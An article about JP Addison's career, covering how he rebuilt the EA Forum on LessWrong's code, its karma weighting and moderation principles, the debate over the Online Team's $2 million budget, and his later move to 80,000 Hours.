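# JP Addison: from software developer to head of the EA Forum, and on to 80,000 Hours

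## Background and the route to the Centre for Effective Altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and act on what they find. They give money to charities they judge unusually cost-effective, and many choose their jobs on the same basis. They disagree a good deal about whether to prioritise global poverty, the treatment of farm animals, or catastrophes that could end civilisation.

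The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that serves the effective altruism movement as a whole. It runs conferences, supports local groups and operates the EA Forum. CEA's *Meet the team* also lists staff for online courses, for community health (the people members can bring problems to) and for EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill co-founded CEA and, according to *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, the non-profits Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

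The EA Forum is the movement's public discussion site. It opened in 2014, and according to the Forum's entry on its own history, its first content came from a group blog that had run since 2012. Volunteers ran the site until the movement outgrew the arrangement, then handed responsibility for it to CEA, which promised in *Changes to the EA Forum* to leave things "largely as-is" in the near term. In November 2018 CEA relaunched the Forum on new software.

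JP Addison is the developer who built that second version. He later led the team that runs it, left CEA in 2025, and now builds an AI career advisor at 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, and it has focused on AI since 2025.

Addison's career is on record mostly because of the Forum, where much of EA's public argument takes place. For some years, very few people did the Forum's engineering. In March 2021, Addison and a colleague, Sam Deere, answered Forum users' questions about software work at CEA in *AMA* ("ask me anything") (Addison and Deere, 2021). Addison wrote there that the Forum had one developer of its own, not counting the programmers of LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI whose software the Forum had adopted.

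That session is the nearest thing to an interview, and Addison wrote most of the other sources, which are profiles, Forum posts and a farewell post. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours have each published a short staff biography in the third person, but employers tend to compile these from what the employee sends in. This matters little for degrees and job titles, which few people would invent on a site their colleagues read. It matters more for judgements of how good or important the work was, where the outside testimony comes largely from friends. Lizka Vaintrob, who worked with Addison on the Forum, commented under the farewell post, *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum* (2025), that the work had received "significantly less acknowledgement than it deserves". She may well be right, but people are unlikely to criticise a friend's work under a farewell post.

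### From methane data to effective altruism

Addison studied physics at Georgia Tech, with a minor in Chinese, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. On a hackathon page of AI Tinkerers, a group for people who build things with AI, he lists his degree as a Bachelor of Science. Neither biography gives a graduation year.

Addison then worked at an aerospace startup. According to 80,000 Hours, he spent two years there building data pipelines, which are software that processes raw measurements in steps until they are usable. In the 2021 session, Addison named the company as Kairos and said he had been its sixth employee. The company flew spectrometers on airplanes to find methane emissions. A spectrometer measures light at each wavelength, and methane absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so a leak shows up in the readings. Addison's title was data engineer. He was not yet a web developer,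 so his next job was a bigger change than it might appear.

Addison writes in a profile on the EA Forum that he came to effective altruism (EA) in 2015 by reading the entire archive of Slate Star Codex, a blog where the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published long essays on medicine, science, politics and, fairly often, EA. He adds that he found EA "naturally compelling".

Addison also co-founded the South Bay Effective Altruism meetup, according to Giving What We Can's staff biography of him, so he was helping to organise the movement before CEA paid him to do so. By 2021 there were about 250 EA groups around the world, according to Brian Tan, a community organiser in the Philippines.

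### A change of priorities

The same Forum profile describes how Addison's view of what was most worth supporting changed. He first donated to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and then to the Good Food Institute, which promotes plant-based, cultivated and other substitutes for animal products. After that he settled on "meta-EA", with existential risk from AI as his "object-level preference".

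Meta-EA is work that strengthens the EA movement, such as running a conference or a discussion site, in the hope that other people will do more good than they otherwise would. Object-level work tackles a problem directly. AI x-risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. So Addison ranked building up the movement first, and would pick AI if he had to choose a single problem for direct work.

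He dates none of these moves after 2015 and does not argue for them in the profile, but they clearly run from well-tested interventions towards more speculative ones. Bed nets are backed by randomised trials, while the case for meat substitutes depends on guesses about technology and consumers. The case for meta-EA requires even more assumptions. The movement's members must do a lot of good, a site or an event must make them do noticeably more, and the increase must exceed what the same money would have achieved if spent on nets. Anyone who doubts one of these claims should prefer nets, but it is hard to accept all three and still justify funding only one charity when a whole movement could be improved.

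Addison's later donations are a partial check on the stated ranking, since they cost him money. He describes himself as a long-time member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire, according to the organization's *Where are the GWWC team donating this year?* (2024). In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Here's where CEA staff are donating in 2023* (2023), he explained that for several years he had looked for projects that large funders would pass over for reasons unrelated to the projects' expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by likelihood). His example was political campaigns, where spending limits stop a big donor from filling the gap.

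In 2023 he switched to meeting the pledge by salary sacrifice, taking less pay so that CEA kept the difference. Money that went from CEA to him and then to a charity could lose as much as half its value to tax, under some assumptions. He had accepted that loss as long as his donations reached places the foundations could not. But by late 2023 ordinary non-profit projects, including CEA, were struggling to raise money, and the loss had become hard to justify. He was also asking donors to fund the Forum, and wanted to show that he thought it was a good use of money by funding it himself. He did the same in 2024, and said he hoped the movement's funding would recover enough for him to go back to supporting niche causes.

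This is consistent with both putting meta-EA first and liking his employer, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

The same autumn, he took up a related question, whether donors should divide their money among several charities. In *Dialogue on Donation Splitting*, published in November 2023, Addison opened with the standard case against it. The argument concerns a donor who gives less than $100,000 a year and wants to do the most good. The donor's first dollar should go to the charity that can do the most with it. Unless the gift is large enough to use up that charity's best opportunities, every later dollar will also do the most good there, so the donor should give everything to that one charity.

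His partner in the dialogue, Eric, answered with a case about many donors. Suppose 1,000 people have $1,000 each and all agree that charity A is slightly better than charity B, but A runs short of good uses for money after a few hundred thousand dollars. The best division of the million might be $700,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If everyone follows the standard argument, A gets all of it, but if everyone gives $700 to A and $300 to B, the charities receive that division without anyone having to track the donations.

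The disagreement then shifted to how similar EA donors are and whom the advice is for. Addison at first thought that donors' choices would need to be very closely correlated for Eric's argument to work, but he came to find it quite plausible that the community as a whole should split its donations more. He still defended giving to a single charity for a donor who knows roughly what the others will do. A commenter pointed out that donors do not all give at once, and that large funders can top up in February whatever the December donors neglected. This point seems to deserve more weight than either side gave it. Addison supported first one charity and then the other, which suggests that he already believed in giving to a single charity, although he does not say that he gave to only one at a time.

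In the profile, Addison says he tries to take a "wholehearted approach to morality", which he contrasts with seeing it as an obligation or an opportunity. EA is usually presented to newcomers in one of those two ways, as a duty to strangers or as an exciting chance to achieve a lot cheaply. He does not explain his own approach further there.

### The first job at CEA

Addison's first work at CEA was on Giving What We Can's site rather than the EA Forum, for which he became known. According to Giving What We Can's biography of him, he worked as a CEA developer with "Sam", evidently Deere, on technical projects for the pledge organisation, including its website and the platform where members track their donations.

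Members who make a pledge of this sort give to many different charities over decades, so they need a platform that adds up their donations. In 2021, Deere described the system that Giving What We Can had shared with EA Funds since 2017, with one database behind both. When a user entered a new payment, the database sent out a message, and a separate payments program picked it up and contacted the payment company. Once the money had gone through, another program emailed a receipt. Deere had been at Giving What We Can since 2015 and had built EA Funds himself in a few months, so Addison was working on a colleague's existing system, and the biography does not credit him with particular parts of it.

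It is also undated, but it doesn't mention the Forum, which suggests that it describes the period before Addison took the Forum on in 2018. His farewell post supports this, since he recalls that he had been writing code for the web for only six months when he began adapting LessWrong's software. He most likely spent those six months on the Giving What We Can work.

By 2021 Deere and Addison had split their work, with Deere on Giving What We Can and EA Funds and Addison on the Forum. They still met weekly to set each other's goals, measured in units of about half a day's work, and programmed together for a couple of sessions.

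A user asked them how CEA differed from a commercial job. Addison said that CEA gave him even more control over his projects than Kairos had, and that he could say what he really thought was best in the movement's own vocabulary, since "nobody blinks an eye when I talk about expected value". He called the chance to do good directly the best perk of the job. But Kairos had offered more mentorship from experienced people, including one engineer who had taught him a great deal. CEA and Giving What We Can were both hiring programmers that month, and the session was partly an advertisement, which is a reason to trust his praise of CEA slightly less. That reason doesn't apply to his remark about mentorship, which also fits the farewell post, where he says he "barely knew what I was doing" when he took on the Forum.

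### Roles and dates

Addison usually describes his career in years of service rather than calendar dates, so some dates have to be inferred. 80,000 Hours says he spent seven years at CEA. He had left by June 2025, when Sarah Cheng, who took over the Forum, reported his departure in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025). This suggests he joined CEA in about 2018, after two years at Kairos.

It is harder to establish when Addison became head. He became an engineering manager two months before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. He became interim head of the Online Team, the CEA staff who run the Forum and some other web projects, when his manager Ben West moved up to run CEA. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* is dated 4 April 2023 but does not name West's replacement on the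 team.

The word "interim" was later dropped from Addison's title. Addison's Forum profile lists the title "Head of the CEA Online Team" and five years of work on the Forum, which would suggest 2023. But people often update the title on a profile without changing the rest, so it is safer to say only that the change happened by March 2025, the date of the newest post listed with the profile. West had said he would serve until a new executive director started, and CEA's current chief executive joined in February 2024. That would have been a natural time to make Addison's role permanent too, but this is a guess.

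Since leaving the staff, he has kept one tie to the Forum, as a moderator. Cheng's farewell, *Moving on from the EA Forum*, thanks him in that role.

| Date | Role | Source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Newcomer to EA, through Slate Star Codex | Addison | None about the year |
| 2015 or later | Co-founder, South Bay EA meetup | Giving What We Can | Before CEA; no year given |
| About 2016 to 2018 | Data engineer, Kairos | 80,000 Hours; Addison and Deere | Length stated, years inferred |
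| About 2018 | CEA developer for Giving What We Can | Giving What We Can | Undated biography |
| 2018 to 2022 | Developer of the EA Forum, also its product manager by March 2021 | *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum*; Addison and Deere | Starting month unknown |
| From about September 2022 | Engineering manager | *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum* | Month inferred from the FTX collapse |
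| From about April 2023 | Interim head of the Online Team | *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum*; Centre for Effective Altruism | Month inferred from West's appointment |
| By March 2025 | Head of the Online Team | Addison | "Interim" may have gone as early as 2023 |
| October 2024 | Handed daily running of the Forum to Cheng | *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum*; Cheng | None about the month |
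| By June 2025 | Left CEA's staff; planned a short spell as a contractor | *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum*; Cheng | Exact day and length of contract unknown |
| 2025 or 2026 onwards | AI Product Engineer, 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours; AI Tinkerers | Starting date unknown |

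## Building the second EA Forum

When Addison took on the EA Forum in 2018, it was a small site running on old software. In *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum*, he recalls that it had 300 to 400 monthly active users and worked poorly on phones, and that its hosting company was threatening to shut it off. Ryan Carey, the Forum's founder, asked CEA to take it over, and the work went to Addison.

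This account combines events from two different years. Carey's request led to the handover in July 2017, when the hosting company, Trike Apps, was still providing its servers for free, according to *Changes to the EA Forum*. The threat came later. In mid-2018 CEA published a plan for a new Forum, signed by Addison and four colleagues, and reported that Trike Apps would have to stop hosting and maintaining the site at the end of the year. CEA had struggled to improve the site in the meantime because its developers did not know the code.

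The claim about phones was also too strong. In a comment on the farewell post, the volunteer who had written the old Forum's mobile version said it was "a bit of a hack" but did work. Addison agreed, and said the trouble he remembered was probably with posts pasted from Google Docs, whose lines ran off the screen.

### Four options

CEA looked at four ways to replace the site: customise a ready-made forum package, repair the old code, adapt LessWrong's code, or write something new.

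Addison wanted to use a ready-made package. He doubted that anyone in 2018 still needed to write their own forum software. The main candidate was Discourse, a widely used forum program, which he thought was fine for questions and customer support. But its interface encouraged short, low-effort posts, and the EA Forum existed largely for long posts. CEA found no package that suited the Forum as well as LessWrong's software did.

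Trike Apps advised against repairing the old code, which it considered brittle and hard to run on anyone else's servers. It had built the first Forum from LessWrong's original software, according to the launch notice, *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*. That software was a modified copy of Reddit's. If CEA had kept the old code, it would have taken over a program that LessWrong's developers had already given up on. They describe it as difficult to maintain, and they replaced it with a complete rewrite that they began in 2017.

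CEA expected that building a forum from scratch would mean repeating much of the LessWrong team's work and quite possibly arriving at the same design.

That left LessWrong's rewrite, the code now called Forum Magnum. It had run a live site for nearly a year. A full-time team maintained it, worked close to CEA's developers in Berkeley, and planned to give advice and support. The team had also moved LessWrong's posts and accounts off the old software, so it knew how to move the Forum's. But the code was young and wasn't backed by a large group of volunteer programmers or a big company, so CEA would have had to maintain it alone if the LessWrong team had lost interest.

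Addison's inexperience was another reason to borrow code, though CEA did not mention it in its published reasons. He had six months of web programming experience and could hardly have written a whole forum before the servers were shut down.

Addison says that he and the Forum owe "a large debt of gratitude" to Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who helped him adapt the code with little incentive beyond caring about the result. Habryka did have some other incentives, since CEA was planning a formal support arrangement with LessWrong, and Habryka (2018) wrote in *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched* that the outcome of CEA's changes would inform LessWrong's development. But these don't seem enough to explain why he would help a beginner through an unfamiliar program.

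### A fork kept close to the original

A fork is a copy of a program's source code that a second team can change without affecting the original. The two versions tend to diverge as each team fixes different bugs and adds different features, until neither team can easily use the other's work.

CEA planned to prevent this by treating LessWrong's code as "upstream", the source of the Forum's updates. It preferred that Addison submit his changes to LessWrong instead of making them only in the Forum's copy. If LessWrong accepted a change, both sites could use it, and the Forum would also receive whatever LessWrong's developers had written in the meantime. CEA meant to make few local changes, mostly to the site's appearance, which would leave most of the maintenance to people who understood the code. The drawback was that the Forum took on LessWrong's design decisions unless somebody made an effort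 to change them.

LessWrong's developers helped prepare for the new Forum by reworking parts of their code in the summer to make it easier to copy and restyle, according to *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018). CEA hoped to switch sites by early September, but it was still running a small private test version that month, and the new Forum opened in early November. In a comment on Habryka's announcement, the Forum's lead developer, presumably Addison, described the site as forked "with fairly minimal changes". Within a week, one user complained that the Forum and LessWrong were "almost indistinguishable" once the logo had scrolled out of view.

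The arrangement was still in place in 2021. In a question session with Addison and Deere that year, Addison said that the Forum was keeping up with LessWrong's code and still submitting its changes upstream, and he directed would-be volunteers to LessWrong's repository. But one of CEA's original arguments for the code had weakened. In 2018 CEA had cited its use of well-documented components, including Meteor and Vulcan, two frameworks that supply the basic parts of a web program. By 2021 the developers had removed both, and Addison called Vulcan "relatively immature". He also thought the automated testing was poor, because it was hard to isolate one piece of the program from the state of the rest.

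### Ranking posts and weighing votes

The old front page listed the newest posts first. CEA replaced this with a slightly modified version of the ranking used by Hacker News, a technology news site. That ranking combines a post's votes with its age, so a popular post stays near the top for a while and then sinks as newer ones overtake it. CEA's version also factored in engagement.

Every new post used to push the others down, so an author who published rough notes took space from somebody's finished essay. Under the new sorting order, a post that gets no votes takes very little attention away from other posts. CEA hoped that people would therefore publish more unfinished work, and it became less worried about posts that merely linked to other sites.

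In September the plan was for each post to start on its author's personal page and reach the front page through upvotes or a moderator's choice. CEA had simplified this by the launch. *What's Changing With the New Forum?* (Gertler, 2018) described two categories, Frontpage for the ideas of effective altruism and Community for organisational news and the movement's internal affairs. The split was meant to let newcomers see the ideas first.

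CEA also took over LessWrong's system of weighted votes. Each user's karma sets the weight of that user's normal votes, cast with a click, and strong votes, cast by holding the button down. These are most of the steps that CEA announced in 2018:

| Karma at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
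| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 16 |

A user with 1,200 karma is between the 1,000 and 2,500 thresholds, so their normal vote is worth 2 and their strong vote 6. A new account's votes are worth 1, whether normal or strong. Suppose a newcomer publishes a post, which starts at 1 because the software counts the author's own vote. Four other newcomers upvote it, bringing it to 5. If the user with 1,200 karma then downvotes it, the score falls to 3 with a normal vote or −1 with a strong one.

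The weights rise slowly after that. A strong vote is worth 6 at 1,000 karma and 16 at 500,000, and in 2018 nobody on the Forum had a strong vote worth more than 8. A normal vote is now worth at most 2, according to the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page, while the scale for strong votes hasn't changed.

One risk of its plan that CEA listed was that the new karma system was more "elitist". It argued that people who had contributed a lot should have more say than someone who had just opened an account, because this would keep the standard of discussion high. It added that the users with the most karma held a variety of worldviews, which would guard against a "tyranny of a few users". Nothing in the design guaranteed that this variety would last beyond 2018.

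A commenter on the plan saw a different problem in copying LessWrong's karma system. The commenter thought there was a real chance that karma was subtly harming discussion on LessWrong, perhaps by affecting people's motivation, and that nobody on either team understood such effects well. If karma was doing harm, using the same system on both sites would harm both communities.

The argument holds even if no better system is available. Suppose two voting systems each discourage 10% of good comments. If they fail in unrelated ways, only about 1% of good comments (10% of 10%) will do badly under both, so most good comments that one site discourages can still do well on the other. If the second system is a copy of the first, the same 10% will do badly on both. The commenter suggested making the Forum's version deliberately different, for example by averaging votes instead of adding them, and by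 hiding the scores.

A member of CEA's team replied that the shared code had seemed like a way to reduce risk, since it made the site easier to maintain, but accepted that sites using it would also share any risks in the design. The priority, however, was to change as little as possible during the move. This was sensible because the servers were about to be shut down, though it postponed the question until users had built up karma under the new rules and could lose out if those rules changed.

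The worry about elitism came back in April 2025. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, described a loop in which people with popular views get more upvotes, which give their own votes more weight, and then use those votes to reward others who agree. Toby Tremlett, who works on the Forum, answered that weighted voting helped make moderation sustainable, and reported usually agreeing when users voted a post below zero. This agreement is weak evidence, because someone who had come to share the site's tastes would probably agree either way.

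Another user said that if the system entrenched existing opinion, there should have been more sign of it by then, but controversial posts still changed minds fairly often. A critic replied to such defences that the people most put off by karma had already left and would not be answering the poll. Both points are reasonable, but commenters offered only anecdotes and no measurements that could settle the matter. One commenter found a flaw that has little to do with elites. Users choose how often to cast strong votes, so someone with 100 karma who casts them constantly can have more influence than a veteran who rarely does.

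### From a few hundred users to 3,500

In his farewell post, Addison compares the old Forum's 300 to 400 monthly active users with 3,500 in 2025, roughly a tenfold increase, but he does not define "monthly active users". West (2021), in *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year*, counted 727 logged-in users who viewed at least one page in October 2019, 1,140 in October 2020 and 1,954 in October 2021. If Addison used the same measure, the number had about doubled within a year of the relaunch. Use had been falling since early 2023, so the 2025 figure is below the peak, although Cheng (2025), in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?*, noted that use was still higher than in early 2022.

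The Forum certainly became much bigger, but how much of the growth came from the new software is less clear. West accepted that some of it came from the movement's rapid growth and from the pandemic, which was keeping people online. But the movement's growth cannot be the whole explanation. A commenter reported that Forum members made up 20% of respondents to the annual EA Survey in 2018, 30% in 2019 and 38% in 2020. All three figures are too high because Forum members are more likely than others to fill in the survey, but the rise is probably real.

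West's evidence was that LessWrong and the 80,000 Hours website had grown very little in the year when hours spent on the Forum doubled. This suggests that the Forum was doing something right, but LessWrong ran nearly the same code, so the cause is more likely to have been something specific to the Forum than the shared software. CEA had hired two more engineers, copied in hundreds of older articles from EA organisations, and helped a prominent writer republish a popular series. One reader gave much of the credit to Gertler, whose friendly comments had made the Forum less intimidating. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng describes being surprised that the team's technical work also seemed to have little effect on use during the later decline, including a change that adjusted the front page's speed to how often each person visited.

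The choice of software may still have mattered. Without a replacement, the Forum would have lost its host at the end of 2018. But the effect of choosing this software over Discourse or some other package is hard to judge, because there is no version of the Forum running on one of those to compare it with.

The Forum's basic design and most of its original code came from LessWrong. Addison adapted them for a second community, maintained them, and sent improvements back. At the launch, a member of CEA's team told LessWrong that the Forum "wouldn't exist as it does without you". When a reader of the farewell post praised the site's navigation and ease of use, Addison answered, "Much of the credit belongs to LessWrong!"

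### The move to a new codebase

In the farewell post, Addison wrote that the Forum now had the best software for long posts with threaded comments, and offered to help others set up their own copies. A year later, his former colleagues were replacing it. Etherington (2026) wrote in *EA Forum Update* that the code was "steeped in technical debt", meaning old shortcuts and outdated parts that make each change slower. Hosting was expensive, and crashes often took a long time to fix. CEA had less than one full-time engineer for the Forum. The two judgements are compatible because Addison was describing what the software offers readers and writers, not the work needed to maintain it.

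The partnership with LessWrong had also changed. Until recently the two sites had run exactly the same code with different settings. In 2025 LessWrong converted that code to NextJS, a newer framework for building websites, using very large AI-generated changes. Etherington thought this had worked well for LessWrong but would not have suited the Forum, and started a new codebase on the same framework. CEA had in effect chosen the option it rejected in 2018. The main argument against it then was that CEA would be duplicating LessWrong's work, but this mattered much less once the two sites had different needs. A commenter suggested that AI coding tools had also made rewrites less foolhardy.

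Another commenter asked why the Forum needed its own code when there were about 10,000 forum packages. Addison had the same question in 2018. A user replied that the packages were generic and lacked features such as karma, separate votes for agreement, and the Forum's wiki.

The team is replacing the site one page at a time. The first release, in June 2026, covered the home page, the page that displays posts and a few minor ones, which receive a little over 80% of the traffic. Etherington expected the new version to be easier to test and cheaper to run, saving between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. With only a handful of pages finished, it already had more automated tests than the old code, which Addison had complained in 2021 had too few.

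The new site had some early faults. One user could no longer copy a post to LessWrong, apparently because the site was intercepting a request that only the old code could handle. Forum Magnum still runs the pages that the team has not replaced. Etherington expected replacing them to take another 12 to 18 months, so parts of the software that Addison adapted in 2018 should remain in use until at least the middle of 2027.

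## Running the Forum and the Online Team

Addison had managed engineers for only about two months when the FTX exchange collapsed in November 2022. West moved up to run CEA about five months later, although Addison's own brief account makes it sound as if he became interim head of the Online Team straight after the collapse. In early July 2023, the team introduced Addison as West's successor in *AMA: We're the Forum team (and we're hiring)* (2023).

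Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, betting on an internal prediction market, expected a permanent executive director to arrive in six months to a year. It took ten months. Major changes of strategy had to wait until then, according to the Centre's *CEA: still doing CEA things* (2023), so Addison was running a team whose purpose somebody else might soon redefine. When a user asked about the future of the Forum, he replied that it was a hard question to ask "an agile team without an executive director".

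The team had eight full-time staff, including Addison. He was still one of its four engineers, alongside a product manager, a designer, an executive assistant and Lizka Vaintrob, who was responsible for content. They worked remotely, but Addison expected people to be free for meetings between 5 and 7 pm GMT on weekdays.

For the first half of 2023 the online team worked mainly on the Forum, because of what Addison called "the community spike", a surge of argument about the movement's own affairs. In normal times he wanted 30% to 60% of the team's effort to go to new projects. He also guessed that they should try to take the software beyond EA and its neighbouring communities.

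### How moderation worked

Addison and Vaintrob moderated the Forum with help from contractors and volunteers. Facilitators, who approved new accounts and sorted new posts, earned $30 an hour, and moderators earned $40. Addison budgeted $20,000 a year for this help, assuming that everyone would be paid. At the moderators' rate, that would pay for 500 hours a year, or about ten hours a week.

Much of the work was removing spam. Vaintrob counted roughly 2,550 spam accounts banned in 2022, up from 806 the year before. There were few trolls, and Addison said the team had not needed to "shoot first, ask questions later".

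Regular users who behaved badly were harder to deal with, and the moderators had a handbook for such cases. In February 2025, Addison published part of it as *Some moderation team principles* (Addison and Lizka, 2025; Vaintrob posts as "Lizka"). He said that Vaintrob and another former colleague had written it, that it had hardly changed in two years, and that he still endorsed it. He therefore deserves some credit for keeping to these principles, but not for working them out. He was careful to call them aspirational.

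The handbook argues against moderating too much. If moderators warn or ban people for reasons that others can't predict, users become anxious and avoid anything that might attract attention, including criticism, which the Forum needs. Moderators also have biases, and may be quicker to step in when somebody attacks something they like. But moderating too little also does harm. Users who expect insults stay away, and a quarrel can get much worse while the moderators are still discussing it.

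One safeguard is to ask "Could this be a policy?" before intervening in an unusual case. Suppose a moderator wants to lock a heated thread about a charity they admire. The policy would be to lock every equally heated thread about any charity. A moderator who wouldn't do that should probably leave this thread open too. The test is rough, since almost any action fits some acceptable policy if the policy is narrow enough, but it at least makes the moderator state a reason that applies to other people.

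The handbook also requires more consultation when a mistake could do more harm. A moderator can post a suggestion or warning without consulting anyone, but must consult the rest of the team before a ban or other restriction. This seems right, because a moderator can apologise for a bad warning, while a wrongly banned user may never come back. But consultation is better at catching hasty decisions than prejudices the whole team shares. The handbook addresses this partly through openness, saying that moderators should be able to explain their decisions, and that reasonable people who learned more about how those decisions were made shouldn't be upset.

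### Vaintrob's account of Addison

When Addison left CEA, Vaintrob wrote the most detailed description of him as a colleague. It is a friend's tribute, and Vaintrob admitted that it felt odd to post it publicly, but parts of it are specific enough to be informative.

Early in Vaintrob's time as a moderator, the moderators suspected a user of breaking a rule, but the evidence was private, perhaps a pattern of votes. The team could have looked it up, but it had no standard process for doing so, and no one had clearly told users when staff might inspect their data. As Vaintrob remembers it, Addison arranged a process, probably involving several people, that gave the moderators the fact they needed without anyone seeing the private information.

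Vaintrob called the memory "fuzzy" and the incident fairly minor. The moderators' usual procedure for suspicious voting uses a similar idea. One developer examines the data and passes on an anonymised version, and some of the moderators learn who is involved only if that version looks bad enough. Addison's improvised process may have influenced this procedure, but Vaintrob does not claim it did.

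Vaintrob also credited "JP energy" with protecting the team from mistakes associated with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. The Forum team judged itself partly by monthly users, clicks and hours of engagement, and in 2021, according to West, it aimed to double those hours in a year. A forum can meet such a target by encouraging quarrels. Vaintrob gave no example of a decision that Addison changed, and said the team had never been close to serious trouble of this sort, so it is hard to judge how much he protected it.

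Vaintrob also writes in the tribute about being upset in late 2022 and early 2023 by the communications policy of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA. Talking to Addison helped Vaintrob decide what to do. He also taught Vaintrob a good deal about how trust works in a community and what makes authors post. They often disagreed, which Vaintrob found useful too. This is good evidence that Addison was a valued colleague, but little evidence about whether the team he led was worth its cost, which was what other users were asking.

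### The dispute over cost

The argument started when Addison said in the July 2023 session that the Online Team spent about $2 million a year, 75% of it on people. The spending on people came to nearly $190,000 per employee, including taxes, travel and retreats; the average salary was about $120,000. He compared the team to a technology start-up that spends most of its money on development in the hope of later returns. With less money, the team would have fewer staff and invest less in the future. But he would not have accepted double the funding, because he wanted to keep the team small enough to feed with two pizzas.

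A user objected that this was a lot to pay for "a glorified subreddit" (subreddits are Reddit's discussion boards, most of them run by unpaid volunteers). Sharang Phadke, the product manager, replied that the Forum encouraged longer and better discussion than social media did. Phadke added that the budget had been much lower before 2022 and had risen as FTX's money came in and the movement grew.

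By West's count, monthly users nearly tripled between October 2019 and October 2021, before most of the new spending. This raises the question of what the extra staff added.

Nuño Sempere, a researcher who had written more than 100,000 words on the Forum, thought they might have made it worse. His *Brief thoughts on CEA's stewardship of the EA Forum* (October 2023) traced the front page from a plain list of posts in 2018 to a page with an expanding sidebar, pinned posts, symbols and reactions. He preferred Hacker News, which had kept its slim design and served 5 million monthly users with three moderators. He guessed that the last $1.5 million a year spent on the Forum had done net harm, though he had not modelled this in depth, and advised CEA to go back to about one developer and one content person.

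Sempere also considered the opposing case. If the Forum had 500,000 visitors a year, and improvements to it stopped 1% of them from drifting away from EA, those 5,000 people would be worth $50 million at $10,000 each. But he thought that when people guess 1% in such calculations, the true figure is often closer to 0.01%. At that rate, the improvements would retain 50 people, worth $500,000, or a quarter of the team's annual budget.

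The number of visitors also matters. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Cheng, 2024) estimated that the Forum had 20,000 to 30,000 users in the year to September 2023, including those who never logged in. If improvements kept 1% of 25,000 users involved, the same method would give $2.5 million, slightly more than the budget. The result depends almost entirely on that percentage, which nobody had measured.

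His complaint about moderation was weaker. He felt that moderators had acted against disagreeable people he liked, but when he checked their log, they seemed to intervene rarely. In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (Sempere, 2024), he wrote that moderators had banned people who had perhaps had a bad day, when they could have worked with them. Another user read the comments he linked to and thought many were extremely rude. His criticism did apply a standard the moderators accepted, since their own principles ask for empathy towards people they ban.

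Addison does not seem to have answered Sempere in public. The closest thing to a reply is what he had said about the budget in July, three months before the essay. His decision that autumn to give up part of his salary also showed that he thought CEA worth funding, but his confidence in his own team won't persuade a critic of it. Sempere did not blame Addison. He thought that CEA's leaders had been wrong to expand during the FTX years, and that the people they hired might well have done good work. Much of that expansion happened while West ran the team.

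The best-known outside defender was Oliver Habryka of LessWrong. In March 2024 he pointed out that the Forum had about eight times as many active users as a few years earlier, which Sempere's account had left out. A critic had divided $2 million by 4,000 monthly users to get $500 per user. Habryka thought even $500 was reasonable, since Facebook earned about $200 a year from each American user, and he expected the true figure to be $50 to $100 after counting readers who never logged in.

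He was assuming that only 10% to 20% of traffic came from logged-in users. Another user pointed to a graph that put the share at about half, which would make the cost closer to $250. Several people raised a bigger problem with the Facebook comparison. Facebook's revenue reflects what advertisers will pay, but the argument was about whether the last million dollars spent on the Forum improved it. Habryka answered that the old LessWrong and the first EA Forum had both been run cheaply, and he estimated that such neglect left a forum with about a fifth of the use, or killed it. But Sempere was proposing two full-time staff, which is a good deal more than neglect.

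### Cheng's answer

Cheng (2024), a member of the team, replied to the essay a year later, on 1 October, in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*. She wrote that she was speaking only for herself and had not found Sempere harsh. She defended the busier front page, saying that its section for "quick takes", which are short and less polished posts, had encouraged more discussion and that LessWrong had copied it. A LessWrong developer confirmed in a comment that it had worked well there. Cheng did not address the complaint about moderation because she had not been involved in moderation.

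On cost, she explained that $2 million had been the highest budget the team ever had, and had applied for only about six months. These are the figures that staff gave for different dates:

| Date | Online Team staff | Annual budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 5 | Much less than $2 million | Cheng; Phadke |
| January to March 2023 | 10, the peak | About $2 million | Cheng |
| July 2023 | 8 | About $2 million | Addison |
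| October 2024 | 6 | About $1.6 million | Cheng |

About $960,000 of the 2024 budget was for staff. Cheng estimated that they had spent 90% of their time on the Forum over the previous three years, which makes roughly $860,000 a year for Forum staff. The real figure was lower, because several of them, including Addison, took less than their full pay. The Forum also had other costs, since the rest of the budget paid for software subscriptions and overheads, and much of that was for the Forum's benefit. If 90% of the whole budget went to the Forum, it cost about $1.4 million. Sempere's figure was too high for 2024, but not by enough to undermine his argument.

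Cheng's more important claim was about the value of one more engineer. The team had listed a year's engineering work, estimated how much good each piece did that would not have happened otherwise, and credited the marginal engineer with a share. The 90% confidence interval was entirely above the break-even point. If this is right, it is a fairly good answer to Sempere, because teams usually do their most valuable projects first, so the earlier engineers should be worth even more.

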